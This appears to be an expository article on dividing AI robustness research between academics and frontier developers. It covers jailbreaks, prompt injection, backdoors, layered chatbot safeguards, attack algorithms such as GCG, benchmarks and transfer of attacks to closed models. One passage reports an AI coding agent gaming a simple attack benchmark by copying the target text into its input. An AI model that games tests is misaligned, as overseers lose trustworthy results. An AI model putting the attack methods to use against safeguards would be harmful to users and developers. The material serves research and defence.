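# Dividing AI robustness research between outside researchers and frontier developers

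## What robustness research involves and who has access to what

In AI, robustness is how well a model or system keeps its intended behaviour when someone deliberately tries to break it. Robustness researchers devise attacks, build defences and test whether the defences hold. Some work for frontier developers, the companies that train and deploy the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Others work at universities, nonprofits, government institutes or other companies, or on their own. They may all study the same chatbot, but they have very different levels of access to it, which affects who can usefully do which work.

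The field grew out of image recognition, where researchers found in 2014 that small, calculated changes to a picture could make a neural network mislabel it. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, give the usual formal definition. For a model f and an input x, the quantity of interest is the worst case:

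δ*(x) = the maximum of d(f(x), f(x′)) over all x′ in C(x)

Here C(x) is the set of altered inputs open to the attacker, and d measures how far the output moves. A robust model has a small δ*. Computing δ* exactly is intractable for most practical networks, so researchers set bounds on it. A successful attack shows that the worst case is at least that bad, and a mathematical certificate shows that it is no worse than some limit. Certificates are very hard to obtain for large language models, so attacks are the main evidence, but a failed attack is little evidence of what a better one would do. C(x) and d are also hard to define for language, because an attacker can type anything and people disagree about which answers count as harmful.

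### Jailbreaks, prompt injection, poisoning and backdoors

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks partly by whether the attacker controls the messages sent to the model, the documents it reads, its training data or its parameters.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block, and it requires only sending the model messages. Suppose a bookshop's chatbot has been told never to reveal how a detective novel ends. A customer asks it to play a retired butler reminiscing about the case, and in that role it names the murderer. A universal jailbreak would be a wording that gets the chatbot to reveal the ending of nearly every novel in the shop.

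In prompt injection, the attacker is usually someone other than the user, and the instructions are inside material that the model reads. For example, a hotel owner might hide a line in the hotel's web page telling AI systems to praise its breakfast. When a traveller asks an assistant to compare three hotels, the assistant follows the hidden instruction and praises that hotel's breakfast. In their taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection, because they also use "prompt injection" for attacks in which users override an application's own instructions.

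Data poisoning means planting material in a model's training data to change what the model learns. A village might fill gardening sites with the claim that it grew the world's tallest sunflower, and a model trained on those sites might repeat it. This is practical because developers scrape much of their data from the web. Some datasets are published as lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy a few of the domains and replace the content.

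A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a model might review films sensibly but give every film five stars when a request contains the words "purple teapot". Poisoned data or direct tampering with the parameters can create a backdoor. Ordinary testing will rarely include the trigger. Backdoors can also survive fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples.

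### One request through a deployed chatbot

A deployed chatbot is a model with several other systems around it. Suppose a chemistry teacher asks one why nobody should mix bleach with ammonia. Developers arrange their safeguards differently and change them often, but the question will pass through roughly the following stages. (Some safeguards act earlier still. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from August 2026, includes the filtering of training data and evaluations before release.)

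**Account check.** OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post about the model GPT-6 Astra, says that accounts the company rates as higher risk get a more conservative model, which refuses a broader range of risky cybersecurity requests. The same request can therefore be answered on one account and refused on another. An academic testing from a single account does not see the rating, as the developer does, and may be measuring the more conservative model without knowing it.

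This is a practical worry because robustness testing looks a good deal like misuse. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a page for customers who use its models through a programming interface (API), says the system may occasionally flag legitimate security research. A flagged customer gets an error code and may lose access temporarily. The page mentions thresholds but doesn't give their values. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. It received 398,000 appeals in that period and overturned 42,000 bans. Outsiders cannot tell from these figures how many of the people who never appealed had done nothing wrong.

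**Input classifier.** A classifier, a separate model that labels text as harmful or harmless, now scores the teacher's question. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes running several at once, each to detect a particular kind of harm. If the score stays below the threshold, the teacher notices nothing, but the developer sees the score and how close it came to the threshold.

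The developer can also see how the classifier affects ordinary users. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a production-grade version of Anthropic's system in which a lightweight first check passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second check that uses more compute. The paper reports that the full system refuses 0.05% of production traffic. Outsiders could not have measured this rate because they don't have access to the traffic. Yet anyone designing a defence needs some estimate of it, since a defence that blocks attacks is of little use if it also blocks legitimate users such as chemistry teachers.

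Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests. OpenAI reports a refusal rate of 91.5% for Astra on the company's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An outsider can read a refusal but often cannot tell what caused it. At Anthropic, for instance, a classifier can add instructions to the model's prompt in the middle of a conversation, and the user sees only a more guarded reply. Schwinn and colleagues describe a 2023 case in which academics found that attacks computed on open models also worked on the largest proprietary ones. Some of the proprietary models soon began to resist the attacks, but outsiders could not tell whether the models had become more robust or the companies had added a filter. A developer, by contrast, can switch off one layer of defense and run the test again.

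An **output classifier** checks the model's answer, sometimes while the model is still writing it. An outside researcher may see the text stop partway or an error interrupt it. The developer sees which classifier fired and what text triggered it. Some systems score the question and answer together, so the division between input and output classifiers is a simplification.

**Logging and later review.** The developer may still analyse a conversation after the user has left. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation just after replying. The assessment, which the user doesn't see, records any harm and its kind, whether Claude refused, and a priority score for human review. On Claude Fable 5, this caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones,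 at a false-positive rate of 1%. Other tools summarise many conversations from one account to catch misuse that looks innocent in any single message.

Outsiders learn from the logs only what the developer decides to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents case studies of operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and describes them as the most notable cases, not typical ones. The case studies are therefore useful for learning what attackers try, but they are poor evidence of how often attackers try it.

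Some failures are invisible to outside researchers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one that Anthropic itself disclosed. From May 2025 until April 2026, the company's bioweapon classifiers did not run on traffic through its human feedback platforms, where roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges. An academic testing the public chatbot during those months could have found its classifiers working properly.

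### Levels of access

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that most outside evaluators have only black-box access, meaning they work with the model's outputs alone. This access shows testers the behaviour that users would get, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls it the minimum for an informative audit. However, testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists what deeper access adds. The table draws on that list, adds logs, and assumes a frontier model whose developer keeps its weights (its parameters) private.

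| Access | What it adds | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Reading the answers to chosen inputs | Any customer; most outside evaluators |
| Output probabilities | Seeing how likely each next word was, so that near-failures show up | The developer; some API customers, in limited form |
| Fine-tuning | Testing whether a little retraining brings out hidden or forbidden behaviour | The developer; customers where it is on sale, within the developer's limits |
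| Classifier scores | Seeing how close an attack came to getting through | The developer; a few government testers |
| A model without safeguards | Telling what the model can do from what the safeguards stop | The developer; a few government testers |
| Full weights | Inspecting internal states and computing attacks from them (white-box access) | The developer |
| Training data | Searching for poisoned material; seeing what the model could have learned | The developer |
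| Production logs | Measuring real attacks and mistaken refusals | The developer; others read published summaries |

The main government testers are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says both received unprotected models, prototypes of new safeguards, internal documentation and live classifier scores. They could develop an attack on the unprotected model first, then refine it against one layer of protection at a time. An academic with an ordinary account has to get past all the layers at once and learns little from a failed attempt.

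Developers have reasons to limit what they share. Leaked records of what gets past a classifier would help attackers, and researchers have used output probabilities to work out parts of a proprietary model's architecture. The usual compromise is structured access, which gives researchers privileged access under the developer's controls.

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. An academic with enough computing power can then inspect the model, fine-tune it and remove its refusal training without asking permission, which is deeper access than government testers usually get to a closed model. But Schwinn and colleagues observe that researchers still know little about the training data or the safety measures that went into the model. The download also lacks the account checks, classifiers and millions of users of a deployed system, so it is more useful for studying models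 than whole systems.

### Absolute and comparative advantage

With all this access and more computing power, a developer's researchers may well be better than academics at almost every task in the field. Even if they are, they need not do every task, because the work should be divided by comparative advantage rather than absolute advantage. In economics, a group has an absolute advantage in a task if it gets more done in the same time, and a comparative advantage if it gives up less of other work to do it.

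In an invented example, a developer's team can do 6 defence checks (attempts to break a defence, with a report on how it held) or make 4 classifier improvements in one researcher-year. An academic team can do 3 checks or make half an improvement. The developer has the absolute advantage in both, but it gives up only one and a half checks for each improvement, while the academics give up six.

If one developer-year goes into checks and two academic-years go into improvements, together they yield 6 checks and 1 improvement. If the two groups swap tasks, the developer-year yields 4 improvements and the two academic-years yield 6 checks. The swap adds 3 improvements and loses no checks, without anyone working longer or becoming more skilled.

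A check is worth less when the party being checked carries it out, which the example leaves out. A developer has a product to sell and can choose which test runs to publish. Charnock and colleagues point out that outside reviewers have no such clear conflict of interest, and Schwinn and colleagues compare academics to independent "white-hat" hackers, who are free to break things and have a strong incentive to. By this reasoning, the 6 academic checks are worth more than the 6 they replaced, so the swap gains more than 3 improvements.

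Poor access has the opposite effect. The arithmetic depends on academic checks being as thorough as a developer's, but a check that uses only outputs may miss a weakness that classifier scores or internal states would have revealed. The rate of 3 checks a year also depends on access. A team that sees only refusals can spend months trying to work out which layer produced them, while someone at the developer could look it up in the logs.

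## Choosing a problem an outsider can work on

An academic who can't see classifier scores or logs can still pick a problem that doesn't require them. Two position papers try to identify such problems, and both begin with the disappointing record of defences for image classifiers. Over the past decade researchers proposed a great many of these defences, and other researchers broke most of them, often with attacks that already existed. Both papers warn that research on language models is repeating this pattern.

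### The case for smaller problems

Schwinn and colleagues, academics in Munich and Montreal and at MIT, put much of the blame on how researchers measure jailbreaks. A typical study collects harmful requests, runs an attack meant to make the model comply, and then has a second language model, the judge, label the answers as harmful or harmless. Changing any of these steps can raise or lower the attack success rate, the share of requests on which the attack works. For example, one widely used benchmark counts reciting copyrighted text as a failure. Some developers never tried to prevent this, so their models look less robust even though nobody has broken a safeguard.

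Later work from the Munich group measured the problem. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) tested one well-known attack on one small Llama model and got success rates from 71% to 85%, depending on details such as the template around the user's message and the numerical precision of the parameters. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with human labels on 6,642 answers and found that the judges matched the labels only slightly more often than chance. One judge had already flagged all of these answers as harmful, so the judges would do better on a sample that included plain refusals. But attack success rates count flagged answers, and an attack that makes 10,000 attempts at each request will probably find a harmless answer that the judge wrongly flags.

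Schwinn and colleagues want academics to work on parts of the problem they can measure, alongside the realistic studies. They propose using narrow datasets, for example, because checking whether an attack makes a model use slurs is far easier than judging harm in general.

Another option is to replace harm with a stand-in objective. Researchers could train a model to withhold a key unless the input contains a secret phrase, then see whether an attack can extract the key. Nobody has to judge whether an output is harmful, and because researchers know in advance that some input releases the key, they can attribute a failure to the attack. The paper suggests that companies supply such models, since academics know little about the defences in real products.

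The trading firm Jane Street came close to this in February 2026, when it released three models with hidden triggers, plus a warm-up model, as a public puzzle. In *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, a participant, tushard, relays the firm's results: about 15 people solved the warm-up, three found the full trigger and behaviour for the first model, and nobody fully solved the other two. Those scores are hard to dispute. But even a planted trigger can have unclear boundaries. The warm-up trigger was meant to be the first 15 digits of pi, but the model often reacted to any mention of pi.

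Schwinn and colleagues also ask developers for research APIs that keep a model version available for a guaranteed period. Developers already meet part of this request. According to *The Transparency Debt Created by Undocumented Model Updates*, dated Claude identifiers refer to fixed versions, and Google's stable Gemini versions ordinarily stay fixed. But developers retire old models, and Anthropic says one downside is that this restricts research on past models. Even if a model stays fixed, the classifiers in front of it may change. A single API also wouldn't suit every researcher. *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models* found that the access researchers need varies greatly by area.

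The last proposal is to set up public leaderboards, share code, and have reviewers discourage attacks that have no open implementation. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for language-model robustness research, provides some of this shared code, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* used its attack implementations. Getting people to adopt a toolbox is harder than building one. Beyer and colleagues say that researchers often find existing toolboxes inflexible and frustrating, and that academia gives too little credit for maintaining them.

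### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

*Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is more pessimistic. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic and two at ETH Zurich, so the complaint doesn't come only from people without access. They argue that language models have made the field's problems harder in three ways, which show up clearly in three research areas.

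Unlearning, which means removing something from a trained model, has become harder to define. It used to mean removing the influence of one training example, so that the result matched a model trained without it. That problem has exact solutions. With language models, researchers want to remove a whole subject, such as the Harry Potter books or knowledge of bioweapons. A model can learn the plot of Harry Potter from reviews and Wikipedia, so there is no definite list of examples to remove. It is also unclear where bioweapons knowledge stops and ordinary virology begins.

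Jailbreaks are a harder problem to solve than attacks that alter images. Pixel values vary smoothly, so an attacker can calculate which tiny change to an image will do the most damage, make it, and repeat. Words don't vary smoothly, so the same calculation is a poor guide to changing text. Rando and colleagues say that human attackers still outperform automated methods. This also hurts defenders, who can't train a model against the worst attack if no program can find it.

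Data poisoning, for example, is hard to evaluate. To learn what a few poisoned documents did to a model, a researcher would ideally train the same model again without them and compare the two. One training run for a large language model can cost millions of dollars, so an academic usually can't make the comparison at full scale.

Rando and colleagues accept two reasons for writing a paper in this field, real-world security and scientific understanding, and want authors to say which one they have. For security, they consider an attack on a vaguely defined target worth reporting if the potential harm is clear and immediate. For scientific understanding, they recommend formal, well-defined problems, much as Schwinn and colleagues do.

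Many jailbreak papers satisfy neither. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, a 2025 post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, Rando compares them to entries in a new version of the ImageNet image-recognition competition, each raising a success rate by a few points. Researchers already know that role-play can jailbreak a model, so another fictional scenario teaches them little. Some colleagues replied that incremental papers bring people into the field and build shared knowledge. Rando largely agrees, but would rather see those people work on more promising problems.

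Schwinn and colleagues think weak search algorithms are a main reason that nobody can measure robustness well, so they would welcome a better algorithm even if it exploits a known weakness. In a post, Rando calls such work academically uninteresting. But a better algorithm makes robustness measurements more accurate, and the improvement is worth having if it is large enough to change which defences look sound.

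### Objections to simplified problems

Both papers print objections to their own positions. Schwinn and colleagues leave theirs unanswered in place, but the rest of the paper supplies replies.

Simplified problems may stop resembling real threats. Real attackers must get past filters and account monitoring as well as the model itself. People have also found that simple rewordings of a harmful request got past most leading models, a weakness that automated attacks had missed. Supporters of simplified problems reply that these problems complement realistic ones, and that improving a search algorithm has little to do with deciding what counts as harm.

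*Claudini* (2026), by researchers at several European institutes and MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, supports this reply well. The researchers had AI coding agents write and test attack algorithms on the meaningless task of getting small open models to output ten random tokens (word fragments). They then tried the algorithms on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a much larger model from another family, trained to resist prompt injection. The best algorithms succeeded on all 50 test instructions, compared with 82% for the best earlier method after automated tuning.

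The random-token task was also easy to game. Within eight attempts, an agent running GPT-5.5 found that it could copy the target text into the starting input. This gave the best score of any agent on that task, but did worse than the tuned older methods on SecAlign. A method that wins on a simple task therefore needs to be tried on a realistic one. SecAlign itself had no classifiers or account checks around it, and the attackers could read its parameters. So the reply holds up for the step from a simple task to a hardened model, but *Claudini* did not test the step from a hardened model to a whole product. A better search on a fixed task also would not have found the rewordings.

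A second objection is that capabilities move too fast. Results on today's open models may soon be obsolete, and academics may spend years rediscovering mistakes that companies have already fixed. Schwinn and colleagues answer that open models are catching up and that nobody knows how to make even a small, 7-billion-parameter model robust. That is a fair defence of working on the problem, which has outlasted many generations of models, but a weaker defence of any individual paper. *Claudini*'s agents beat more than 30 published methods, mostly by combining them and adjusting their settings, which is how people have produced many attack papers. Yet the agents depended on the earlier work: on the random-token task, where lower is better, the Claude agent reached a best score of 2.12 starting from a single old method and 0.12 with the full library. Published methods were still useful as raw material,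 but designing one more variant by hand looks like a poor use of a doctoral student's year.

Perhaps none of this matters if developers can surround a weak model with enough safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers++* offers the best evidence for that view. Over an estimated 1,736 hours, testers made about 198,000 attempts to break the production-grade system and found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. Rando and colleagues grant that layers protect users, but they object that outsiders can't measure the worst case when systems are complex and secret.

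The Anthropic paper itself supports that concern. Testers in the company's bounty programme had also failed to find a universal jailbreak for an earlier version. Experts outside the programme then found some, using automated tools and considerable effort. The layers may well be the best protection available, but the evidence that they hold depends on who has tried to break them, so outsiders still have work to do.

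### Five questions for sorting problems

The two papers' arguments and the differences in access suggest five questions to ask before starting on a problem, though neither paper gives a procedure for choosing one.

1. Does the work need secret data, such as classifier scores, unpublished training data or closed parameters? If so, an outsider needs the developer's agreement.
2. Does it need production traffic? This deserves its own question because a developer can lend a trusted academic a classifier more easily than its customers' conversations.
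3. Does its value depend on independence? A company's verdict on its own defence is worth less than a stranger's, whereas anyone can rerun an open algorithm.
4. Can the result be published? An academic career depends on publishing, and other researchers can't build on a result they never see.
5. Will it outlast the next model? A developer can repeat a measurement at every release, while an academic paper may appear after the model has gone.

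If the answer to either of the first two questions is yes, an outsider can't do the work without special access, whatever the other answers are. If the work must be independent, an outsider who lacks permission should seek access, because the work would lose its value if the developer did it. The answers to the last two questions are matters of degree.

### Better attacks on a fixed open model

Suppose an academic group wants a better algorithm of the kind that *Claudini*'s agents wrote. The algorithm searches for a short string x that, added to a prompt, makes the model produce a chosen target text. It tries to minimise a quantity called the loss:

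L(x) = −[log p(t₁) + log p(t₂ | t₁) + … + log p(t_T | t₁, …, t_{T−1})]

Here t₁ to t_T are the tokens of the target, and each p is the probability the model gives to the next token when x is in the prompt. If the model is certain to produce the target, the loss is zero. A computer can calculate the loss exactly, without a judge.

The work needs no secret data or user traffic. The group can download the model, and each attack in the random-token experiments was limited to 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, which take minutes on one data-centre chip.

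Independence matters little for the algorithm itself, but it matters more when the target is a company's safeguard. *Claudini* also attacked GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight classifier from OpenAI. Its best algorithm succeeded on 80% of 40 held-out requests, against 48% for the best earlier method. OpenAI would have had less reason to look for that result. With only 40 requests, the method that Beyer and colleagues recommend gives 95% intervals of roughly 64–91% and 32–64%, which almost touch. The 80% is also biased upward because it comes from the best-scoring version in a run of 100. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Because the model and code are open, another academic can measure it more precisely by running more requests.

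The results can be published. *Claudini* released all its attacks and code, and it describes the potential for serious misuse as limited because the attacks require access to a model's parameters. However, attacks computed on open models have sometimes worked on closed ones, so a group should consider this risk before releasing anything.

A particular attack string may be useless against the next model. The algorithms that produce such strings are more likely to last, since those developed on models of about 7 billion parameters also worked on one with 70 billion. Agents can now produce variants of these algorithms, so the group might do best to build the test itself: the targets, a fixed computing budget and a realistic model held back for the final check. The answers to all five questions make this suitable work for an academic.

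### A live classifier's false alarms

Now suppose the same group wants to reduce how often a deployed classifier blocks harmless requests. Anthropic's first published classifiers refused 0.38% of production traffic, or 3,800 requests per million. The production-grade version refused 0.05%, or 500 per million. Anthropic measured this on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 using a shadow deployment, in which the new classifier scores real requests without affecting the replies.

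The first obstacle for an outsider is secret data. Tuning this classifier requires its scores and threshold, and part of it uses the internal states of a closed model.

The need for production traffic is even harder to avoid. Anthropic's researchers set two of their test systems to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT. On production traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. An academic with only the public data would have rated them equal, although one refused almost twice as many production requests as the other. Estimating a rate of 0.05% to within a tenth of its value, with 95% confidence, also takes about 770,000 requests. The published rates count all refusals, including correct ones, so someone also has to read blocked conversations to find the mistakes.

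Tuning the classifier is a job for the developer, which already has a commercial reason to stop annoying its customers, so independence adds little. Independence matters more afterwards, when somebody should check that the looser classifier still stops attacks. Anthropic could publish the method and the overall rates, but not a detailed record of what the classifier misses. The settings also won't carry over to the next model, because a classifier that reads a model's internal states has to be refitted for each one.

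An academic could still work on a related problem by building a larger, clearer public collection of harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. Beyer and colleagues say that existing public collections are either small or contain ambiguous examples, while several companies keep larger ones private. A good example of such a request is a question about how to stab a balloon so that it pops. Writing thousands more like it requires no secret data or traffic, and testing a model on each one takes a single reply. The collection wouldn't show how often models wrongly refuse requests in live traffic, but it would give every developer the same hard cases to test.

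## Using open-weight models as a testbed

An academic group looking for better attack algorithms needs a model whose weights it can inspect and modify. With the weights, the group can calculate gradients, which estimate how the loss would change if a given input token changed. It can also record the model's internal states, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, and look for a pattern that separates refusals from compliant answers, or retrain the model to add a defence and then attack the retrained model.

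Developers cannot retire or alter a model that someone has downloaded, so another academic with the same code and settings can rerun an experiment on the same weights years later.

Gradients may matter less than researchers have assumed. The best-known gradient-based algorithm, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), from 2023, uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens and then keeps whichever lowers the loss most. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) adapted GCG to agents, meaning models that operate tools such as email or a bank account, and also tested a version that replaced the shortlist with random picks. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, the random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the gradient version about 25%. Both versions scored candidates by their exact loss, which seems to matter more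 than the gradients for this kind of attack but still requires detailed access to the model.

### Weights without the training data

Most open-weight models come without their training data. Jailbreak researchers can work without that data, but people who study data poisoning often need it. Without it, they can poison a downloaded model during fine-tuning, but they can't search the original data for poison or train a clean copy for comparison.

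A few model families are fully open. Pythia, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, is a set of models of different sizes trained on the same public data in the same order. EleutherAI also published checkpoints, which are copies of the models saved during training. The Allen Institute for AI has released similar material for its OLMo models.

Open data makes retraining possible, but retraining still takes a lot of computation. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens therefore needs about 2 × 10²² operations, or about 15,000 hours on a data-centre chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Training both a poisoned model and an otherwise identical clean one takes twice as long. Academics can reduce the computation by using smaller models and less data, but they then have to argue that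 the result would hold at full size. The study that planted backdoors with about 250 documents tested this question directly.

### Choosing a model

Researchers often choose old models. *Breadth Beats Depth* (September 2026), a paper on attack algorithms, still used Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta released in July 2023. An old model lets readers compare a new algorithm with earlier ones, but it is a poor guide to how developers train models now. A sensible compromise is to use one old model for comparison and recent models from at least two families for the main result.

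The model also has to be good enough at the task. In Hofer and colleagues' tests, Gemma3-4B resisted hidden instructions better than Qwen3-4B, but it also completed fewer of the ordinary tasks users gave it. Some of its apparent robustness may come from failing to follow complicated instructions, whoever wrote them. Practical details can also rule a model out. The group could not run one of its attacks on Gemma because no available serving software supported the model's tool calls.

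### Choosing a benchmark

HarmBench tests whether a model complies with harmful requests. Researchers at several universities and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released it in 2024, with 510 requests and a trained judge to label the answers. Schwinn and colleagues criticise its copyright requests, which make up 100 of the 400 text-only requests and so can shift a model's score by up to 25 percentage points. Anyone who uses HarmBench should report copyright separately or leave it out. *Breadth Beats Depth* also used HarmBench requests, so the benchmark has remained in use longer than most of the models it was built to test.

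JailbreakBench, also from 2024, is the work of academics at the University of Pennsylvania, ETH Zurich and other institutions. It pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on similar topics, to expose defences that refuse everything. It also includes published attack strings, so that later researchers can test a defence against the same inputs. But 100 harmful requests are too few to separate two algorithms that perform similarly. If an attack succeeds on 50 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 40% to 60%. Developers may also have trained on the requests and strings, which have been public for two years, so a low success rate could partly reflect memorisation.

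The usual benchmark for prompt injection is AgentDojo, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at ETH Zurich built in 2024. An agent works in a simulated office, bank, travel service or Slack workspace. It gets an ordinary task, such as summarising emails, but the material it reads includes an instruction from an attacker. Ordinary code then checks whether the email was sent or the money was transferred, so the benchmark doesn't need a language model as judge. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) describes a version with 629 attack cases. The version in *SecOPD* (2026), a defence paper from August, has 949. In May, *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models from six providers on AgentDojo.

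Results for each setting are more informative than an average. The average over all cases can mislead because 560 of the 949 cases are set in the office, where Hofer and colleagues found attacks hardest. When they planted an unoptimised malicious instruction, it worked about 25% of the time on Slack, about 20% in the bank and almost never in the other two settings. If those rates held for the whole benchmark, the average over all cases would be about 6%, while the average of the four settings would be 11%.

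A more serious fault is that the attacks supplied with AgentDojo are weak. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) had a second language model remove suspicious text from tool outputs. This cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 58% to zero, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack from 83% to 74%. They concluded that the field needed harder benchmarks. They also found bugs and flawed success measures in the existing benchmarks and released corrected versions, so researchers need to state which version they used.

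*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a successor that rewrites the hidden instructions in response to what works. PIGuard, a classifier designed to detect injections, had stopped every standard attack on a GPT-4o-mini agent, but 28% got through after rewriting. The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) identifies another weakness in such benchmarks: the agent's next step typically depends only on the user's request, not on anything it discovers along the way, so an attacker can succeed with a fixed template. Real assistants often have to read a file before they know what to do next.

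Some developers now use private tests. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), the security company Gray Swan attacked the model in 85 scenarios taken from agent sessions, using Shade, a system trained to write prompt injections. Gray Swan had trained Shade against Claude models, and the report advises caution when comparing models. Academics can't rerun Shade. The closest public substitute may be the evaluation kit from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), released after a Gray Swan competition. It contains 41 scenarios in which agents use tools, write code or operate a computer, but researchers have to supply most of the attacks.

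### What an experiment costs

Hofer and colleagues report that an attack tailored to one task took about 1.5 hours with GCG on an NVIDIA H200, a data-centre chip. It took 0.6 hours with Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), in which one language model writes injections and another grades the results. The group made four attempts on each of 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. For one target model, that comes to about 480 chip-hours with GCG, or 20 days on a single chip, which would cost $1,440 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. TAP would take 192 chip-hours, and there would also be fees for the GPT-5 calls that wrote the injections.

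Attacks designed to work across many tasks took longer, at 21.9 hours per attempt with GCG and 2.4 with TAP. For comparison, *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* (2023) reported about 12 hours on two older A100 chips to compute one jailbreak string. Many university groups can afford experiments of this size. The pretraining run described above would cost about $44,000 at the same rental price, and twice as much with a clean twin.

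### The 2023 transfer study

An attack transfers if it was computed on one model and also works on another. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) made transfer widely known. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon, the Center for AI Safety, Google DeepMind and Bosch, introduced an attack method called GCG and used it on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco to produce suffixes, which are strings of mostly meaningless text to put after a harmful request. They then tried the suffixes on closed models with 388 requests.

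| Closed model | Request alone | Better of two suffixes from Vicuna | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 31.7% | 66.0% |

The last column counts a request as broken if at least one suffix worked, and some of those suffixes were also made using Guanaco. Google's PaLM 2 had a harder test than the others because the researchers checked eight answers to each request and counted the attack as successful if any of them complied.

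GPT-3.5's high rate may be largely due to the choice of Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT conversations. Earlier research on image models had shown that attacks transfer especially well between a model and another trained on its outputs. The results in *TAO-Attack* (2026) fit this explanation. A suffix computed on Vicuna worked on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models were low.

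Zou and colleagues told the companies about their attack before publishing and expected some of the exact strings to stop working. When some closed models soon began to resist the attacks, outsiders could not tell whether the companies had made the models more robust or only patched them. An academic can compute new strings by the same method. If the new strings work, the company made only a narrow repair, such as blocking the published ones. If they fail, the model may be more robust, or a filter may be blocking the attack. Zou and colleagues already suspected that Claude's chat interface had a content filter that its API lacked.

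### Transfer since 2023

Meaningless suffixes transfer badly to newer closed models. Hofer and colleagues took GCG injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them on seven other models. The injections succeeded between 22% and 36% of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception, at up to 7.7%. Transfer can fail even between closely related models. In *Snare* (2026), suffixes that worked on a base model stopped working altogether after light fine-tuning of that model.

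Attacks in ordinary language seem to transfer between models better than GCG suffixes do. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), an algorithm refined simulated conversations against one open model, and the same conversations then succeeded at high rates on closed frontier models. This makes sense if such attacks exploit tendencies that many models share, whereas a GCG suffix exploits quirks of one model's parameters.

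In the Gray Swan competition, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models with hidden instructions. Dziemian and colleagues later published 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but on no closed model. These 95 were selected from a much larger set, so they don't show that the transfer rate from Qwen to closed models is zero.

The transfer test ran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B never worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They worked 25% to 64% of the time on more vulnerable models, and the most vulnerable model in the competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is closed. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. Transfer therefore seems to depend more on how robust the source and target models are than on whether their weights are public. These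 rates may be somewhat inflated, since participants could adapt an attack from one model to another during the competition.

CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a podcast interview from 24 September 2026, shouldn't count as a second finding that jailbreaks transfer from small models. Its description mentions jailbreaks found on small open-weight models that "transferred straight to frontier systems", but gives neither model names nor dates. The guest, Matt Fredrikson, co-authored the 2023 study and may have been talking about it.

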